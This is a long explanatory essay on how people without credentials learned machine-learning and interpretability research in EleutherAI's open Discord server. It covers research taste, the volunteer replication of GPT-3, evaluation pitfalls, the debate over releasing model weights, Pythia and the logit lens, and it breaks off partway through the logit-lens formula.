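# Learning AI safety research without credentials in open Discord communities

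## What newcomers have to learn, and how an open research server works

Since 2020, some people without research degrees or supervisors have learned to do machine-learning research by joining projects on public chat servers. The best known of these servers is run by EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a volunteer attempt to rebuild the language model GPT-3 in the open. It is hosted on Discord, a free chat application where a "server" is a set of text and voice channels that members share. Some of the work there is AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. This includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

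The server is credential-free, meaning anyone can join without a degree, an institutional post or an admission test, though many of the people who became well known there had degrees, were students or had mentors elsewhere. It is also mentor-light, meaning nobody has an assigned supervisor and guidance comes from whichever peers choose to answer. A doctoral student usually has an advisor who vets the problem, reads the drafts and has some duty to speak up when a project isn't making progress. How much a newcomer loses without an advisor depends on what a researcher has to learn.

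### Research taste

Newcomers can learn most of the facts and programming from courses, textbooks and other people's code. Researchers call much of the rest "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, which methods will work, which results to believe and when to stop.

Newcomers have to learn how to choose a problem. For example, a team that has successfully trained a model to answer biomedical questions by searching through papers could next give it tools that scientists use, such as following citations, or let human experts approve and redirect its decisions. Both are sensible, and no quick experiment will show which is better. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) built a test from cases like this one, each pairing the direction that a paper's authors recommended with a plausible alternative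 from a similar paper. In a small pilot, ten people gave 95 answers and chose the recommended direction 61% of the time, so they leaned towards it but were far from consensus.

Designing a test takes a different kind of judgement. LoRA and prompt tuning are two ways to adapt a language model with little compute. LoRA trains small add-on matrices, and prompt tuning trains a short artificial prefix to the input. If one team's LoRA run trains far more parameters than another team's prompt-tuning run, the gap between their scores may reflect only that difference. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives this example to explain why it compares two methods only when both appear in the same paper.

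Newcomers also have to learn which results to believe. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one research idea each, 19 written by human experts and 24 by a language model, and had other experts score the finished projects blind. The human ideas scored significantly higher on overall quality when each of the 181 reviews counted as a separate data point, but the difference was no longer significant when the scores were averaged for each idea, leaving 43 data points. The second analysis is safer because the four or five reviews of a project are not independent, so Si and colleagues did not claim to have confirmed their hypothesis. A beginner who ran only the first analysis would have concluded that the human ideas were significantly better.

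The last part is knowing when to quit. In *Two rules for good research taste*, machine-learning researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes spending years mastering Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods that track many possible models and their probabilities instead of settling on one, before he understood why, in his view, it would never work. His story suggests that having an advisor doesn't guarantee a warning. He was doing a PhD among professors and experienced postdocs who he felt must have known, and none of them had told him.

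Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that research taste, by which he mainly means skill at choosing problems, is slow to learn because researchers get little feedback. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so they find out only a few times a year whether they chose well. His first remedy is to write down a list of ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. He says this takes less effort than doing the research but gives noisier feedback.

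Wen and colleagues measured this noise by showing 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) pairs of ideas from their own specialities and asking which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, coin-flipping would usually score between 36% and 64%, so the result makes strong foresight unlikely but doesn't rule out some. The pairs were not impossible to predict, since a version of GPT-4.1 got 64.4% of the same 45 right after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for searching older papers. Before that training, the model had been close to chance on the wider test set. This fits Olah's diagnosis fairly well, since no human researcher will ever see 6,000 outcomes.

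Si and colleagues found something similar. In most cases, reviewers' scores for the bare ideas correlated only weakly with the scores for the same ideas after somebody had spent around a hundred hours carrying them out. Reviewers who saw results also found weaknesses that nobody had noticed in the proposals. A stranger's opinion of an untested idea is therefore only slightly useful to a newcomer, and an opinion of an experiment is more useful.

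Taste also depends on the community. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well language models anticipate the problems and methods a research community will take up next, warns that a good match does not imply good research. Communities choose a few directions out of many and can choose badly. Olah says that collaborators and advisors heavily shape a researcher's taste, and he suggests asking where one's own community has been wrong in the last few years. Someone who learns research on a single server will pick up that server's sense of what is interesting, including its mistakes.

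### Tacit knowledge and learning from the edge

Garriga-Alonso calls taste tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holder cannot fully write down and that others usually pick up by working alongside them. He thinks nobody can pass it on effectively without direct experience, though he then writes down two rules, so some of it can evidently be put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with the observation that he can ride a bicycle but cannot tell anyone how he keeps his balance. Tacit knowledge also extends beyond bodily skills. Walter Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* includes reading an X-ray, and infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* stresses the role Polanyi gave to hunches and informed guesses in scientific discovery.

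Polanyi concluded that skills need apprenticeship. In a passage that Gulick quotes, he writes that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not know he follows. Chat is a much fuller record of research than a published paper, although it consists almost entirely of words and so seems poorly suited to this kind of learning. It can show what researchers tried first, how they interpreted a strange number, and what they did next.

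Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger gave the standard account of how apprentices move from watching to doing, which they called legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers start with small but real tasks at the edge of a working group and move inward as they become able to do more. In the extracts from their 1991 book reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they insist that this is a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique, so a group cannot simply adopt it. It can be used to examine any group by asking what its newcomers can see and work on.

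Their case studies, which Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* reproduces at length, show how much the order of tasks matters. Apprentices to Vai and Gola tailors in West Africa, who trained for five years on average, learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They began with buttons and cuffs, then sewed the pieces together, and later learned to cut the cloth. Handling finished trousers taught them what the pieces were for, and a botched hem does less damage than a botched cut. Among navigators on a US Navy ship, novices learned partly because the team had to pass bearings and readings to one another aloud, which let everyone present follow the work, though being present was not always enough.

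Newcomers can also lack access to the work they need to learn. Lave's *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* recounts a study of butchers' apprentices in American supermarkets. Managers put them where they were most useful, at a wrapping machine in a different room from the journeymen cutting meat, so the apprentices had real jobs but learned little butchery. Lave also reports the sociologist Howard Becker's argument that teaching is scarce in an apprenticeship and each apprentice has to seek it out. She disagrees with him about apprenticeship in general, but his description seems about right for a server with no assigned mentors.

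### EleutherAI's server in 2022

The fullest account of how the server worked is *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), written by five of its members. Three of the five also listed a university, so some members had academic ties. The paper is specific about the server's structure. Its claims about the benefits deserve some caution, because the five were describing their own organisation and recommending its model to others.

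The server had no formal membership, and people belonged if they said they did. It had a small set of channels for general discussion, from casual talk to technical argument, and another set for running particular projects. A few private channels were used for administration and moderation. Everything else was public by default, so anyone could read project discussions and join in. Phang and colleagues liken this to a laboratory in which anyone may wander the halls and listen to people work. They concede that having few discussion channels led to cross-talk and some chaos, but think it also meant that members knew what others were doing.

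Members did almost all of the work in text, with a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups and a weekly social call, and hardly any video meetings. Members in distant time zones could therefore answer each other hours later, and a newcomer could search a project's history back to its start. Phang and colleagues add that Discord's light-hearted tone made people more willing to share half-supported conjectures and negative results. If so, this matters a good deal for learning research taste, because published papers mostly omit failures.

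Individual members started projects to answer a question or build something, often in response to newly released work. In early 2021, for example, Jianlin Su published rotary position embedding, a new way to give a language model information about the order of words, in a series of blog posts and a preprint. The method had drawn interest mainly among Chinese researchers. EleutherAI members tried it in various model set-ups, found that it matched or beat the alternatives, and explained it to a wider audience in a blog post that April.

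The usual course of a project, as Phang and colleagues set it out, went like this:

1. A member had an idea and often ran the first experiments alone.
2. If these attracted interest, the member recruited volunteers.
3. Once the project had a clear scope, its members could ask for a share of EleutherAI's pooled computing power, such as time on its graphics processors.
4. The project might get its own channel, which passers-by read as an informal newsletter and where they sometimes offered help with a bug.
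5. When it was finished, if EleutherAI members had done a significant part of the work, somebody announced it to the whole server.

The early filter was whether anyone else cared enough to join, rather than a committee's decision. This is a rough test of problem choice, although it measures appeal to the people who happened to be online.

### Reading along, doing a task, having an idea criticised

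A newcomer could learn from this arrangement by lurking, which means reading a community's discussions without posting, as EleutherAI recommended to beginners. In its *Eleuther FAQ*, EleutherAI says that the server is "not really a place for beginners" to learn machine learning, invites them to lurk, and points them to friendlier servers. In late 2026, it still asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

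Lurking might teach newcomers something about how to choose problems and when to drop them. A reader who stays for a few months can see which proposals experienced people pick up, which they ignore, and what becomes of each. One of Olah's exercises is to watch what happens when other people try ideas you have had yourself, and a public project channel lets lurkers do this for free. But they have to predict the outcome before reading on, and no one will notice if they don't. It is even harder to learn when to stop, because volunteers leave for many reasons, and a channel that has gone quiet looks the same whether the idea failed or its owner got a new job.

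Unlike the supermarket apprentices, who had a task but couldn't see the skilled work, lurkers can see the work but have no task. They can get one by taking on part of someone else's project, which Olah recommends for people who are trying to pick the perfect problem before they have any hands-on experience. An early version of EleutherAI's *Get Involved* page, from when the group was building its GPT-NeoX model, listed tasks of this kind. People could find, scrape and clean data, write scripts to load it, or help build an "evaluation harness", software that runs standard tests on language models. More skilled contributors could pick an open issue from the GPT-NeoX code.

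Work like this should teach contributors how to design tests and judge results. Someone who has to decide how a benchmark should score a nearly correct answer learns within days how fragile benchmark numbers are, because the code breaks or another contributor objects. The work teaches much less about choosing a problem, since somebody else has already chosen it. Whether contributors ever get to choose their own problems depends on their initiative.

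Of the three activities on a research server, only proposing an idea for others to criticize tests a newcomer's own choice of problem. The evidence on expert judgement is relevant here, because if five specialists together cannot reliably pick the better of two methods, a few strangers in a chat channel probably can't either. They may still help with the design of the test, since they can spot an unfair comparison, or notice that someone published the same thing last year, without predicting which method will work better. EleutherAI's habit of running a solo experiment before recruiting helped by giving critics some results to look at, though the server could not guarantee that any critics would turn up.

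Phang and colleagues write that they had seen people with minimal computer science backgrounds and no prior research knowledge become core contributors, or lead projects, "within a matter of weeks". They label this an anecdote and do not say how many such people there were, who they were, or how many others with similar backgrounds made no progress. The *Get Involved* page suggests that the last group was large. EleutherAI told readers there that few of its projects were accessible to people new to deep learning, and that it had "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks".

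The fast cases are plausible. Several weeks is enough time for a capable person to learn a codebase, become useful and start organising others, particularly in a group where anyone could lead a project without permission. But by Olah's estimate, it takes months to learn whether one chose the right project, so a newcomer who was leading one after a few weeks would usually not yet have had any real evidence of whether their research taste was good.

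## Hobbyists rebuild GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI's first members knew from the start that their problem was workable, because OpenAI had already solved it. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a neural network is trained. The company let selected people use the model over the internet but kept the trained parameters, or weights, to itself, so outsiders who wanted to look inside such a model had to build one.

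### A joke and four releases

In July 2020, Connor Leahy was stuck at home in the pandemic and spending time on Shawn Presser's Discord server, where he saw a paper about training very large models. He later told the Open Source Initiative's podcast that he had remarked it would be fun to try, and somebody replied, "This, but unironically." They did not expect to get far, but Leahy had already trained a copy of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and a Google research programme still gave him access to many TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The group soon flooded the channels on Presser's server and moved to its own, which it called LibreAI and later EleutherAI. EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

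The group first needed training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, and after looking at Common Crawl, a vast public scrape of the web, the members decided to collect something better. After months of work by many contributors, they published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021. It combines English text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. *The Pile* (2021) introduces 14 of these datasets as new. The team tested the collection by training models the size of GPT-2 on it, and these models did significantly better across many domains than models trained on Common Crawl text.

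Three rounds of models followed.

| Release | Date | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB of text | n/a |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Google TPUs |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google TPUs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 96 graphics processors from CoreWeave |

GPT-Neo was hard to build because the team had to write it in an obscure extension of Google's TensorFlow software. They saw the two finished models as practice, left them on hard drives for several months, and were surprised when people cared about them. While a chip shortage delayed the next stage, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used spare TPUs and simpler code to train GPT-J. According to InfoQ (2021), training took about five weeks, and the model's accuracy was similar to OpenAI's published results for a 6.7-billion-parameter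 version of GPT-3.

The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that training took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, and that they knew of no larger model of its type with publicly available weights. It had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, so the volunteers never reached the size they had set out to copy. OpenAI's largest model beat it on all seven standard language tests in the results that EleutherAI (2022) published with its announcement.

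### Who joined, and how

For its first anniversary, EleutherAI (2021) published reflections from ten members. It gave a job or course of study for everyone except the founders Leahy and Gao. One of them, Laurence Golding, a web developer and programmer, was bored when he found the group through a Reddit post, and he spent the next month scraping and processing data. He learned how much tedious work goes into a research paper, and that machine-learning methods often fail to carry over from one dataset to another. He became an author of the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B papers, and helped run the evaluations for the second.

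Janko Prester, a front-end engineer and interface designer, got involved because the machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated working with it. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started as a lurker just over five months before the anniversary. By the anniversary he had helped with the early GPT-NeoX code, worked on papers and taken on the website, and in 2022 he was one of three lead authors on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the group in August 2020, during a paper discussion on another Discord server. He was annoyed that he had no access to GPT-3, and he watched for a while before joining in. When he wrote about this, he was a machine-learning engineer and gave the friends he made at EleutherAI much of the credit for his first stable job.

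Others already had research training. Jason Phang was a PhD student at New York University, Stella Biderman a mathematician and AI researcher, Charles Foster a research and development scientist, and Horace He an AI researcher who also worked on software frameworks. Phang and colleagues remember the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning, which fits the reflections fairly well. Golding and Prester were new to AI research, but they could already write software that the group needed. A newcomer without that skill would have had a harder time.

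The ten had also stayed for months and were happy enough to contribute to a birthday post. He writes that many people, from undergraduates to established researchers, came and offered help, and implies that plenty of them did not stay. None of the ten describes a specific mistake that somebody else corrected. Members helped each other in chat, but they also corrected some of their mistakes by working on the project itself.

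### Learning from a published target

Someone replicating a published model knows roughly what the result should look like. An original project has no such reference, which is one reason a student working on one needs an advisor.

The first help came from OpenAI's published recipe. Black and colleagues could not afford to train a 20-billion-parameter model repeatedly to find the best settings, so they used OpenAI's as a guide. OpenAI had not trained a model of exactly that size, so the team picked a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, between the rates for OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models.

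Copying settings from a paper still takes care. Black and colleagues give the starting learning rate in their text as 0.97E-5, or 9.7e-06. Their configuration file starts the rate at 9.7e-05 and ends it at 9.7e-06, which matches their description of a rate that falls to 10% of its original value. The figure in the text is therefore the final rate, and anyone who used it to start training would begin at a tenth of the intended rate.

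Once training begins, researchers get feedback from the loss curve every few minutes. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software records its loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that came next. A bad setting can make the loss stall or rise sharply within hours. The GPT-NeoX team left its charts public without announcing them, to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom everyone else on the forum ignored for over a week.

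Nobody objected during the team's final readiness checks before the training run, but they had all forgotten to leave enough disk space for the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved partway through training. They decided to clear the disk by hand, forgot more than once, and had to repair the damage after the run crashed.

The last step was benchmarking. GPT-J scored about as well as OpenAI's model of nearly the same size, which gave its makers good evidence that they had not made a large error anywhere in the data, the code or the training. This comparison would have exposed an error that an advisor reading the code might have missed.

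These checks miss small errors. Each layer of GPT-J has two parts that run side by side and share one normalisation step, which rescales the numbers going into them. The GPT-NeoX code accidentally gave each part its own normalisation step, and by the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. Later experiments on small models suggested that the mistake made no difference to performance, so it probably didn't show in the loss curve, but Black and colleagues still reported it.

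A model's loss can also fall during training despite a serious error. *Plumbline* (2026) gives an example in which software that loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for further training swapped the rows and columns in part of every one of its 32 expert sub-networks. The loss still fell, and the run passed checks for stable training, but the loss started at 17.08 instead of the 1.48 expected from a correctly loaded model. A beginner who knows the correct starting loss can catch this error at once, but the direction of the curve alone doesn't reveal it. Replication is a good way to learn mainly because it supplies such reference numbers.

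### A broken file and a different way of scoring

GPT-NeoX-20B was too big for one processor, so the team split each working copy into eight pieces. Their code for merging the pieces had a bug that made the merged model perform worse. The team did not know about the bug when they first announced the model, and they reported that it did worse than the smaller 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model on standard tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag, in which a model must complete a passage.

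Testing the split and merged versions on the same questions would reveal a bug like this, because their scores should match. The check is simple to run, but it was easy to overlook because nobody had deliberately changed the model. For the paper, the team went back to the unmerged version. About a year later, EleutherAI wrote that people who remembered the first announcement were still asking why the model had been disappointing.

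EleutherAI also wrote that the original claim "wasn't in fact true", which is only half right. In the corrected results, GPT-NeoX-20B beat FairSeq on LAMBADA, by 72.0% to 70.9%, but lost on HellaSwag, by 53.5% to 55.4%, a gap Black and colleagues describe as four standard deviations. They first blamed the Pile, which contains a lot of text that isn't ordinary prose. They then noted that this doesn't fit well with their models beating FairSeq's on LAMBADA, a very similar test, and called the HellaSwag result largely inexplicable. Their discussion is a good example for newcomers, because someone who has just found a bug that explains one bad score will be tempted to blame it for the others too.

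The second lesson came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The recommended method is to show a model a question with four options and compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The team tried comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" instead of "C". This raised the same model's scores by about as much as increasing its size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters would have. A reader who saw only the two scores could have mistaken the change in scoring method for a much larger model.

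Scoring whole answers also involves choosing how to compare answers of different lengths. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer tends to get a lower score than a short one even when it is right. EleutherAI's guide to the problem describes several remedies, such as dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, and the top-scoring answer can depend on which one is used.

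Which scoring method gives the higher result depends on the model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. GPT-NeoX-20B got 38.0% when scored on the text of the answers and 26.6% when scored on the letters, barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B, a newer and smaller model, got 50.1% on text and 72.4% on letters. Its lead over GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore 12 points on text and 46 on letters. A plausible explanation is that the older model often had some information about the right answer but could not connect it to a letter.

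Teams had made these choices differently without saying so. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced a public disagreement about MMLU scores to such details. According to Biderman and colleagues' summary of the findings, three implementations of the benchmark gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.

Biderman and colleagues also give smaller examples. One ARC question has five options instead of four, and MMLU results shift by several points depending on whether they are averaged over questions or subjects. They describe their paper as an attempt to write down the field's tacit knowledge about evaluation, some of which they say new practitioners have no clear way to learn. Foster, who lurked in EleutherAI's early days, is a co-author. The server's members had passed this knowledge to people who happened to be around, and they eventually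 wrote down a good part of it for everyone else.

### Somebody else's question

Replication taught these volunteers a lot about which results to believe, but much less about which questions to ask. OpenAI had already decided that a very large language model was worth building and shown that it would work. The volunteers could tell when they were finished by comparing their model with OpenAI's. They did make real decisions, such as what to put in the Pile, but because they copied many of the training settings, they did not find out which ones mattered. Black and colleagues admit that their settings were almost certainly not the best available and perhaps never had been.

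EleutherAI also missed a possible discovery while training GPT-NeoX-20B. They had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, but the loss was falling faster than they expected, and it kept falling when they began a second pass through the Pile. They stopped training in late January 2022. A few months later, the AI company DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which argued that developers had been training large models on too little text for their size. EleutherAI later wrote that it had seen the first hint of this, and had trained on roughly the right amount of text "completely by happenstance".

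The volunteers noticed that their curve looked strange and sensibly let the run continue. DeepMind turned the same kind of observation into a research question and trained many models to answer it. Research taste explains only part of the difference, since DeepMind also had far more computing power. Still, a good advisor might have asked the volunteers why the curve looked that way.

Replication can produce new findings when a copied model behaves differently from the original. The MMLU paper had reported that showing a model a few worked examples did not improve its score, but it had tested only GPT-3. Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models improved substantially with five examples, and concluded that nobody should generalise from a single model.

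By the end of 2022, other groups had released five larger models, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI no longer needed to build models for people to study. In its retrospective, EleutherAI recalled that its members were now free to study whatever they wanted and only had to decide what that was.

### The dispute over releasing the models

Volunteers who helped build these models also helped give them away. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without supervision, retrain it for another purpose, and keep it. EleutherAI can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies. GPT-Neo had passed 100,000 downloads by the first anniversary, and by late 2026 EleutherAI put the total for all its models at more than 100 million.

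By June 2021, EleutherAI had argued publicly that releasing large language models would help safety research. It said that researchers need a model's weights to learn how it works, and that some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. GPT-3 had been around for a year without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI considered models of that size safe enough to study, and thought it better to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that making a model bigger would work, and any well-funded organisation could then build a similar one. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, and argued that society would have to learn to live with machine-written propaganda whether or not companies kept their models private.

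EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues also limited their argument to one release, GPT-NeoX-20B. They reasoned that the leading companies already had better models and would gain little from it, while researchers with less money would gain a lot.

The main objection was that release would speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, and so leave less time for safety. Leahy had once made a version of this objection himself. After training his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, he decided not to release it, explaining in *Addendum* that even a model too weak to be much use for writing text might help somebody create a better one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that access to AI is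 not good in itself, and that what people use AI for matters more as it gets stronger. It rejected the Photoshop comparison, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never been so dependent on social media.

EleutherAI's claim that the knowledge was already out looks mostly right about large companies and governments. The five larger models that appeared by the end of 2022 support it, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft were publishing their own training code. The claim looks weaker for everyone else. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that in 2020 only a few dozen people, all inside large corporations, really knew how to train such models, and he compared the skill to alchemy. If so few people knew how, EleutherAI was spreading knowledge that OpenAI's paper had not when it published its code and taught volunteers in public, which also made its server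 a good place to learn.

Public releases of models helped safety research, but unevenly. Black and colleagues list several papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier releases had made possible. Leahy's favourite example was work from David Bau's laboratory, which edited a model's stored facts so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Biderman later defended EleutherAI's releases on similar grounds in a statement to the US Senate, writing that its founders thought OpenAI's secrecy was holding back research on what such models could do and where they were biased. EleutherAI also saved GPT-NeoX-20B's checkpoints so that researchers could study how a model changes during training, and offered them to anyone who asked, but it had received no serious requests about a year after the release.

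Leahy became more cautious again. In 2022 he left to run Conjecture, a safety company that decided not to publish its models by default. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture wrote a policy on withholding hazardous information within its first few months and encouraged other organisations to do the same. Leahy denied that this was a reversal, saying that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything. He still thought releasing its language models had done more good than harm, but conceded that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea".

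EleutherAI probably could not have judged the question impartially. Phang and colleagues write that people took part because they wanted a capable model to be publicly available, so anyone who thought this was a bad idea had little reason to join. When Biderman announced the deal with CoreWeave in January 2021, she told members that the company would provide processors if they thanked it loudly, tried to make a smaller version of the model, and published the weights. She added that they had planned to do the last two anyway. But if members had later decided that the finished model was too risky to release, they would have had to break their promise to CoreWeave.

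EleutherAI at least gave its reasons in public. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, did not agree with all of them but was glad he could read them. He found Google harder to understand because it was supplying computing power for these copies without explaining why. Outsiders could check EleutherAI's argument and point out its flaws, but they could not stop a release.

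Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they thought carefully about major releases but could not apply the same scrutiny to every public discussion, and relied on members to be responsible. A member could therefore post a dangerous idea in an open channel before anyone had considered whether it should be public. Phang and colleagues also worried that better-funded laboratories would take good ideas from the server and publish them first without giving credit. They accepted this risk in order to work in the open. The loss would probably be worse for a newcomer with no degree or publications, who may have only one good idea to show for a year's work.

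## Joining interpretability projects already under way: Pythia and the Tuned Lens

In December 2022, EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models for studying how a model changes as it learns. Stella Biderman had been working towards it for close to a year. Hardly anyone had wanted GPT-NeoX-20B's checkpoints, but EleutherAI recalls that within a week of Pythia's release, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had got in touch about them. Pythia was much easier to use, because anyone could download it without asking and its smallest model had only 70 million parameters.

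### Sixteen models and their training history

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed a set of models to differ from one another as little as possible. They trained models of eight sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model, one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps until the end, for a total of 2,464. They also published a tool for looking up exactly which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. Among the earlier model families they compared, GPT-Neo came closest, with at least 30 checkpoints per model, while most families included models with only one or two.

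Contributors can then split a vague question about how language models learn into many small jobs. One person can choose something to measure, test it across a series of checkpoints, and see when an ability appears and at what model size. Most of these jobs don't involve training a model, and the smaller models run on ordinary hardware. Because the models train on the same text in the same order, a difference between two of them has few possible causes, so a beginner is less likely to misread it. People can also work on separate measurements without waiting for one another.

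The Pythia paper contains three such studies. USVSN Sai Prashanth ran one on memorisation, which found that memorised passages were spread evenly through training. The team gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 32. Several co-authors had expected the models to memorise more of the text seen late in training, because they thought a model gradually blends new text into what it has already learned, and late passages have less time to blend in. The result showed that they were wrong, and Biderman and her co-authors published it. They advised anyone worried about a model memorising a particular text to put it near the start of training, where they could at least catch the problem before the run finished.

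Lintang Sutawika ran another study, on whether models do better on questions about things that come up often in their training text. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show this pattern about 45% of the way through training, and the smaller ones mostly never did. Without the intermediate checkpoints, he would not have known when the pattern began.

The first version of Pythia had two small inconsistencies. Three of the model sizes were trained on batches of text twice as large as the others, and the two largest models ended training with a learning rate of zero, while the rest ended at 10% of their starting rate. Biderman and colleagues did not expect either inconsistency to change their findings, but they retrained the whole suite, reran every analysis, and replaced the public models in March 2023. This seems the right decision, because the suite's value lies in comparing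 its models. The GPT-NeoX team had left a similar mistake uncorrected, but they had found it partway through a single very expensive run.

### A GitHub issue about bias

Mohammad Aflah Khan saw a tweet announcing the Pythia models and began using them for another project, which never reached a firm conclusion. While looking through the code on Pythia's GitHub page, he found an "issue", a public note about a bug or unfinished task, asking for help with evaluating bias. He told EleutherAI in an interview that the issue led to his first contribution, and that he went on to other projects because he liked the server and kept running into people whose papers he admired.

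The study he joined tested how much a model's gender bias depends on the pronouns in its training text. The team took checkpoints of four of the models with 7% of their training left, then repeated the rest of the training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in bias almost certainly came from the pronouns. If the team had compared two ordinary datasets, they could not have separated the effect of the pronouns from that of hundreds of other differences.

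Khan helped implement one of the two bias tests, CrowS-Pairs, and analysed the results. CrowS-Pairs gives a model two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other, and counts how often the model assigns the more stereotyped one a higher probability. The team had to apply the test carefully because its makers had designed it for models that fill in blanks, while Pythia models predict the next token. Other researchers had also criticised the original questions, so the team used a revised set.

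Swapping the pronouns lowered the bias score at every model size without much harm to general performance. But the score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models' bias was really changing or the test was unreliable. A newcomer probably learns more about which results to believe from a case like this than from a graph with a clear trend.

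Khan was already well prepared when he found the issue, which required an understanding of bias benchmarks. He was a computer science undergraduate at IIIT Delhi and had spent much of his degree on the subject. In his second semester he had joined a university laboratory called LCS2, where he worked on hate speech and bias. His website lists a 2022 paper at KDD, a data-mining conference. On the Pythia paper he gave only his university as his affiliation.

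On a social media profile under the name Aflah, he describes himself as a research software engineer at MPI-SWS, a Max Planck institute for software research, and names Goldman Sachs as a former employer. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists him as a member of its technical staff. ML Anthology's *Khan, Mohammad Aflah* lists five papers, one of which introduces Hubble, a suite of models for studying memorisation. Less than three years after he started out by running one test on somebody else's suite, he was helping to build this one. He and nine co-authors planted chosen passages in the training text, such as extracts from books and invented biographies, so that researchers could check which ones the models had memorised.

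### The logit lens

The Tuned Lens is an interpretability tool that builds on the logit lens, a technique the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A language model like GPT-2 converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Nostalgebraist applied these final steps to hidden states from GPT-2's middle layers, as if each were the last layer.

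The logit lens often gave sensible results, though it could easily have produced gibberish. When GPT-2 processed a passage containing "GPT-3, an aut", the prediction at an earlier layer was "autoreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "autoregressive". The earliest layers tended to give nonsense or only the right part of speech. The middle layers often gave a decent prediction, which the remaining layers refined. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in a hidden state.

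Readers corrected one of the post's conclusions. nostalgebraist had used KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare each layer with the final output. The input looked very different from every layer after it, so GPT-2 seemed to discard its input at once. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence does not behave like a distance, so these charts could not show how far each layer had moved from the input. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring that directly. When nostalgebraist did, the jump after the input was far smaller, and the post now includes the new charts. The two readers could catch the mistake without supervising the work because nostalgebraist had published enough of it for them to check.

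The lens has a short formula. Let hᵢ be the hidden state that enters layer i, and Fᵢ(hᵢ) the correction that the layer adds:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

A model with n layers gets its final logits from the hidden state plus all the corrections still to come. Here Norm rescales the numbers and W is the unembedding matrix:

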